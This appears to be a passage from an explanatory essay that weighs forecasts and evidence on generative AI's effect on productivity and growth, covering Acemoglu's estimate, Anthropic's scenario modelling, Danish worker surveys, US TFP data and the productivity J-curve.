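The 4.6% figure now looks the most out of date. By 2026, only about two years into Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, workers were using generative AI in 5% to 6% of their hours. If he was right about the saving, AI would already have raised TFP by 0.7% to 0.9%, assuming it helped throughout those hours, which is unlikely.

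Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious reading in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the research institute of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude and has an obvious stake in the subject. They estimate from usage records that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, and they assume that people use it 10% of the times they do those tasks. On these figures, AI is involved in 1.4% of work. That is still nearly a third of the way to Acemoglu's 4.6% after about a quarter of the time, and adoption usually starts slowly. The 10% is a judgement, marked down from the 18% of firms that Census Bureau surveys had found using AI in late 2025, because those firms use it for only some of their work.

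Newer evidence has changed the estimated saving per task less. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest that AI lowers the cost of a task by 26% to 36%, which puts Acemoglu's 27% near the low end of the range. Estimates from people's conversations with Claude imply a saving of around 80%, but Korinek and colleagues don't use that figure as a starting point. That seems wise, because people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well.

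A limit of 20% looks low for the early 2030s, since AI already affects 14% of tasks. The 14% is a conservative estimate because cases where AI assists a worker get only half weight and tasks where people rarely use it get none.

In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected about 0.55% more TFP over the decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. When asked about AI agents, which carry out goals on their own, he told Digital Today, a Korean news site, that they are closer to tools for particular tasks than to replacements for whole jobs. An X-ray technician, for instance, does 30 different tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon eliminate the technician's job, but a weaker reason to keep the estimate at 5%, because the formula counts tasks, and an agent that took over ten of the 30 would raise the figure without replacing anyone.

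Acemoglu also has reasons to think that the formula overstates the gain from AI. It leaves out the cost and delay of reorganising firms, and he cites earlier work that predicted at least 20 years of flat productivity for digital technologies. In April 2026 he again argued that widespread automation would not come in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

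### What the calculation leaves out

A more basic complaint is that Hulten's theorem, used this way, counts only the savings on what people already do. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about Acemoglu's paper, calls the method misleading whatever number it produces, and compares AI with international trade. Trade makes existing goods cheaper but also gives people goods they could not buy before, and a sum of cost savings leaves out the benefit of those new goods.

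Acemoglu leaves three possible effects of AI out of his estimate. One is that AI could improve work machines already do, such as controlling stock in a warehouse. He excludes it because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that earlier machines took over. Another is that AI could speed up science, but he doubts this will matter much within ten years.

The omission he discusses at most length is new tasks and products, among which he includes productive ways of reorganising work. He accepts that the gains from these could exceed the cost savings and that they were important for electricity and the internet. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure. He also thinks that the AI industry is more interested in automating work and making money from personal data than in creating useful new tasks, and that better results may require new institutions and regulations.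 Some new tasks may do harm. In a deliberately speculative calculation based on a study of social media, he finds that manipulative uses of AI could add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of GDP.

Electricity shows how much a forecast can miss by leaving out redesign. Energy was at most 3% of factories' production costs, so an economist in 1900 who applied the formula to cheaper power would have forecast a gain of at most 3%, even if electricity had been free. Published estimates imply that electrification raised manufacturing TFP by 13% to 28% in the 1920s alone. The forecast would have failed because most of the eventual saving came from redesigning factories, not because Hulten's theorem was wrong. Acemoglu's 27% also leaves out redesign, because the experiments behind it gave AI to people whose jobs otherwise stayed the same.

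People remember the example of electricity because it succeeded. An economist who had added a generous allowance for reorganisation to the forecast for every promising technology since 1900 would have overestimated many of the gains. Acemoglu's 0.66% is best read as an estimate of what AI would add if firms used it to do their present work more cheaply. He gives no figure for the gains from reorganisation.

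### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Whether the rest is large depends on what kind of invention AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds by their effect on growth. One kind is like the light bulb, which made workplaces brighter and safer. Productivity grew faster while light bulbs spread. Once every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the old rate. Acemoglu's calculation treats AI as this kind of invention, and so did the example above, in which faster diffusion made a fixed 2.9% gain arrive sooner.

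The dynamo was a general-purpose technology that led to further inventions, including new factory layouts. Each invention had its own light-bulb effect, and because these effects overlapped, the period of faster growth lasted longer. The compound microscope made research itself more productive, which led to a continuing flow of discoveries.

Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They base this judgement about the type of technology on signs such as patents and adoption, but describe the evidence of actual productivity gains as "green shoots". They also point out that past growth already includes the effects of earlier computer technology, which are fading. Generative AI has to make up for that loss before it can raise growth above its old trend.

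The microscope effect is tiny in Korinek and colleagues' model. Even when AI transforms the rest of the economy, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. This is partly because they assume that research gets a fixed share of GDP, so AI boosts research only as much as it boosts the whole economy, and that new ideas become harder to find as the stock grows. They call the result a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer told them it was too low, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The result still gives some support to Acemoglu's view that faster science won't matter much at first, because discoveries take a long time to accumulate.

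### How fast could growth become?

Korinek and colleagues use three scenarios to show how much the results depend on the inputs. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Growth without AI would be 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
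| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth by 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario reaches roughly Acemoglu's ten-year gain in six years. The extreme scenario has three times as much of the work done with AI as the modest one, but its TFP gain is about twenty times as large. Most of the difference therefore comes from what AI can do and how much it saves, as did most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel.

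Hulten's theorem is less accurate for gains this large. In the extreme scenario, simple multiplication gives 14.4% more TFP, against 13.4% in the full model. The full model's gain is smaller because people don't buy enough extra of what becomes cheaper to keep its share of spending constant, so further savings apply to a shrinking part of the economy. The economist Diane Coyle makes a similar point about past technologies in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Buying an hour of good reading light took three hours of labour in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP, although the rest of the economy could hardly do without it.

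In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept the most optimistic view of AI's abilities and write that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year would double incomes in that time, which is already a great deal, and 16.6% would multiply them by ten.

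Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows such an explosion. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer holds back output. But they think double-digit growth would require several things to be true together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
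- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Only the first of these is about the speed of adoption. The last may not be necessary, at least for a short burst of growth, since growth reaches 15.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario with almost no help from research. But that scenario assumes the first two, and its model leaves out weak demand. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, and some of the paper's reviewers thought it was better described as a thought experiment. Other reviewers thought the modest scenario was already too low for the data. Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

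## How to tell whether the gain has arrived

We can check the forecasts against the results so far for workers who use AI, firms that have adopted it and the economy as a whole. A gain at one level may not appear at the next. A worker who saves an hour may spend it on something less useful, and a firm can become much more productive but be too small to noticeably change the national figures.

### Workers

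In the most thorough study of workers, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. With the help of Denmark's statistics office, they invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and got about 25,000 usable responses each time. They linked the responses to official records of each person's monthly pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

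Many workers reported saving time. In workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots, supplied a company version and offered training, 93% of workers had used one for work, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT's launch for users and for similar non-users. This removes any lasting difference between the two groups, such as users having been better paid all along. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change their headcount or total payroll.

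This is strong evidence about pay and hours but much weaker about productivity. The researchers had firms' accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't measure output. If a chatbot let someone get 3% more done and the employer passed on a third of that in higher pay, the resulting 1% pay rise would be too small for the study to detect. The records also end in 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

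The Danish workers also reported new tasks. About 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% was fitting AI into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported more work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use. An experiment that times only the person using AI would not measure this extra work.

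Time saved on one part of a job can also create a backlog at the next. If AI helped scientists think of hypotheses faster but not test them faster, for example, untested hypotheses would pile up. A hypothesis contributes little until someone tests it, so the hours saved would overstate the gain in scientific results.

### Firms

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. Employees instead expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

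The executives' forecast amounts to nearly 0.5% a year, several times Acemoglu's figure of less than 0.07 points. The two aren't quite comparable, because the executives were probably thinking of output per worker rather than TFP. Most of them also had not yet seen the effect they were predicting.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives and found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions. They too describe a productivity paradox like those of earlier general-purpose technologies, and think the likely reason is that AI takes time to bring in revenue. But they found that, unlike with the earlier technologies, the typical firm has barely increased its capital per worker.

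Executives may not know what AI has done for their firms, so records of work are a useful check. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of programming, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that both coding assistants and AI agents raised coding productivity. The firms' output of finished software rose by less than the gain in coding would suggest.

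### The national figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

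Output per hour can rise because technology improves, but also because workers have more equipment or skill, or because firms work people and machines harder. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for these other causes, is the closest available measure of improving technology. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares three periods.

| Growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
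|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adjusted TFP | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, but total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Most of the rest came from investment and from firms using workers and equipment more intensively.

The latest TFP figures are weaker still. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that TFP rose 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell 0.4% once adjusted for how hard firms worked people and machines. Technology probably didn't get worse. The adjusted series swung from annualised growth of 2.4% to a decline of 2.2% within those four quarters, so a single year's figure is not very informative.

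As calculated earlier using Acemoglu's cost saving, AI's share of working hours in 2026 implies that it had raised TFP by at most 0.7% to 0.9% in total. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch, that is 0.2 to 0.3 points a year, about the size of the increase Li found. The match could easily be a coincidence, because an effect that small would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in the data.

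### Brynjolfsson's claim and the Federal Reserve review

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the gain was already visible. His main evidence was that the government had cut its estimate of job growth by about 403,000 while the economy grew at 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (quoted in Carrigan 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*). More output from fewer workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that it grew about 2.7% in 2025. The Decoder reports that he thinks the United States has moved past the initial phase of restructuring and training.

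Later figures were less favourable. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports the official estimates of productivity growth, which were 2.1% for 2025 as a whole and 2.5% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. Business output grew at a rate of only 1.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, though this measure excludes some of what GDP covers. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives productivity growth of 3.0% for 2024, so growth slowed in 2025, the year Brynjolfsson was describing.

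Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, disagree with him about the cause of the recent growth. Their review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

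There is another explanation for strong output with weak hiring. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, then let their workforces shrink relative to output. Output per hour would then rise without any new technology. Hours later slowed most sharply in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would see hours slow or productivity growth rise.

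The CSIS productivity data for individual industries stop in 2024, when people were using AI in only about 4% of working hours. They are therefore good evidence that AI did not cause the early part of the pickup, but they don't cover 2025 and 2026. Li's comparison runs to 2025, and its results are mixed. Among the four industries that use AI most, professional services contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education did not. The Federal Reserve economists seem to have the stronger argument, mainly because productivity growth sped up before many people were using AI.

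### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI can also raise GDP simply because companies spend so much on it. A power station added to GDP while workers were building it, before any factory had used its electricity, and the same is true of a data centre.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American GDP. The construction boom alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices had made people richer and led them to spend more, bringing the total to about 0.6%.

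By design, these estimates exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman believes such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Extra demand can still affect the productivity figures. Busy firms work their people and machines harder, and new data centres increase capital per worker. Both raise output per hour even if AI hasn't improved how anyone works, which is another reason to look at adjusted TFP.

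### The productivity J-curve

TFP also has a weakness, because statisticians miss much of the complementary investment a new technology needs. In the national accounts, a new machine counts as investment, but a month that employees spend redesigning how their office works usually doesn't. Productivity therefore looks too low while firms are making these investments and too high once the investments raise output. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips before it rises.

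A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them redesign the firm's work around AI, and the redesign they complete each year is worth five units. In the fourth year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise the firm's output by 4%.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Counted output | Output including redesign |
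|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the second year, although the workers are producing as much as before. In the fourth year it rises by 9.5% (from 95 to 104), but the true increase is 4%. Only part of that 4% is TFP growth. If the redesign has to earn 20% a year to cover interest and wear, two of the four extra units are an ordinary return on a ten-unit investment, and TFP has risen by only 2%.

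In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and colleagues (2025) found that productivity initially dipped among manufacturers that adopted earlier kinds of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish workplaces may be in a similar dip now. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was less sure. He wrote that there may be a J-curve effect for AI, but added "Maybe not" in the same note, which Fortune (2026) quotes.

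The example suggests a way to judge how much productivity growth the J-curve could be hiding. Measured productivity fell in the second year but not in the third, because uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, uncounted investment would have to rise by 1% of output each year, reaching 3% of output. In the United States that is about $1 trillion a year, more than the roughly $840 billion that companies now spend on data centres and their equipment. This seems too much if most firms have done little more than buy subscriptions. Hiding 0.3 points a year would require uncounted investment to reach about $300 billion a year, which is easier to believe.

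### Frey's bottleneck

In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argues that the eventual gain will be disappointing. He says computers mainly made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information, and people could usually rely on the result. A spreadsheet does its sums correctly, and an article found online is the same as the one in the library. AI writes the article itself and can make plausible mistakes, so whoever is responsible has to check it. This takes time and much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this burden the "verification tax".

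He uses the idea to explain why AI helps with some work but not other work. In the call-centre study that McAfee and Acemoglu cite, AI helped because the tasks were standardised and the answers were easy to judge. In a trial with experienced programmers working on their own projects, AI made them about 19% slower, largely because they spent so much time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

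That trial used tools from early 2025, and Chen and Stratton found in more recent evidence that AI does speed up coding. But they also found the bottleneck Frey describes. When firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

A bottleneck like this can offset much of a large gain. Suppose a programming team spends 80 hours writing code and 20 hours reviewing it. If AI halves the writing time, the job takes 60 hours instead of 100, and output per hour rises by 67%. If reviewing also takes twice as long, the job takes 80 hours and output per hour rises by only 25%.

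Even if all this is true, the gain could still be large, because technology can also reduce the work of checking. Automatic tests catch many errors in code, and proof-checking programs can verify a mathematical proof line by line. Checking a legal argument or a diagnosis is harder to automate, but firms can reorganise it. Frey recommends audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards for checking, and says that institutions will take longer to develop these than AI companies take to release new models. If he is right, review limits the gain from AI until firms reorganise, much as shafts and belts limited the gain from electricity until firms rebuilt their factories around the motor. Much of his argument is then a reason to expect a delay.

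It becomes an argument for a small gain if checking stays nearly as slow as doing the work. Frey also warns that if firms hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI can write first drafts, they may later have too few experts to check those drafts.

### Delayed or small?

A large gain still to come and a small one already here would look similar in today's national figures. Firms that have redesigned their work around AI should provide better evidence. If AI's potential is small, redesign won't make much difference. If the gain is merely delayed, these firms should pull ahead of similar firms that only bought subscriptions, and their lead should grow as they finish reorganising. North Carolina's electrified mills were likewise ahead of their rivals well before the national surge of the 1920s. The Danish study comes closest to this test, and workers reported larger benefits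 where employers encouraged chatbots, but a proper test would need to measure those firms' output.

Data on how much firms are spending on redesign would also help. Heavy spending with no improvement after several years would suggest that the gain is small. Light spending is harder to interpret, because it means both that the J-curve can't be hiding much at present and that most firms haven't yet tried the changes that would bring a larger gain.

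Output growth is another clue. According to the CSIS analysis, American output grew by about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, well above its usual 3%, as productivity rose. The years since 2022 look more like the period after the financial crisis of 2008–09, when productivity rose mainly because firms cut hours. This is not conclusive, because AI could also raise productivity by replacing labour. But hours should then fall most in the industries that use AI most, and the CSIS analysis did not find this.

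A productivity boom can be hard to recognise at first. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a period of fast productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, that probability was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP. The signals were similarly mixed when the model used only data up to 1997, although the computer boom had already begun. That is a good reason not to rule out an AI boom yet, but the 1990s are a single case, chosen because a boom did follow, so they don't show how often mixed signals appear without one.
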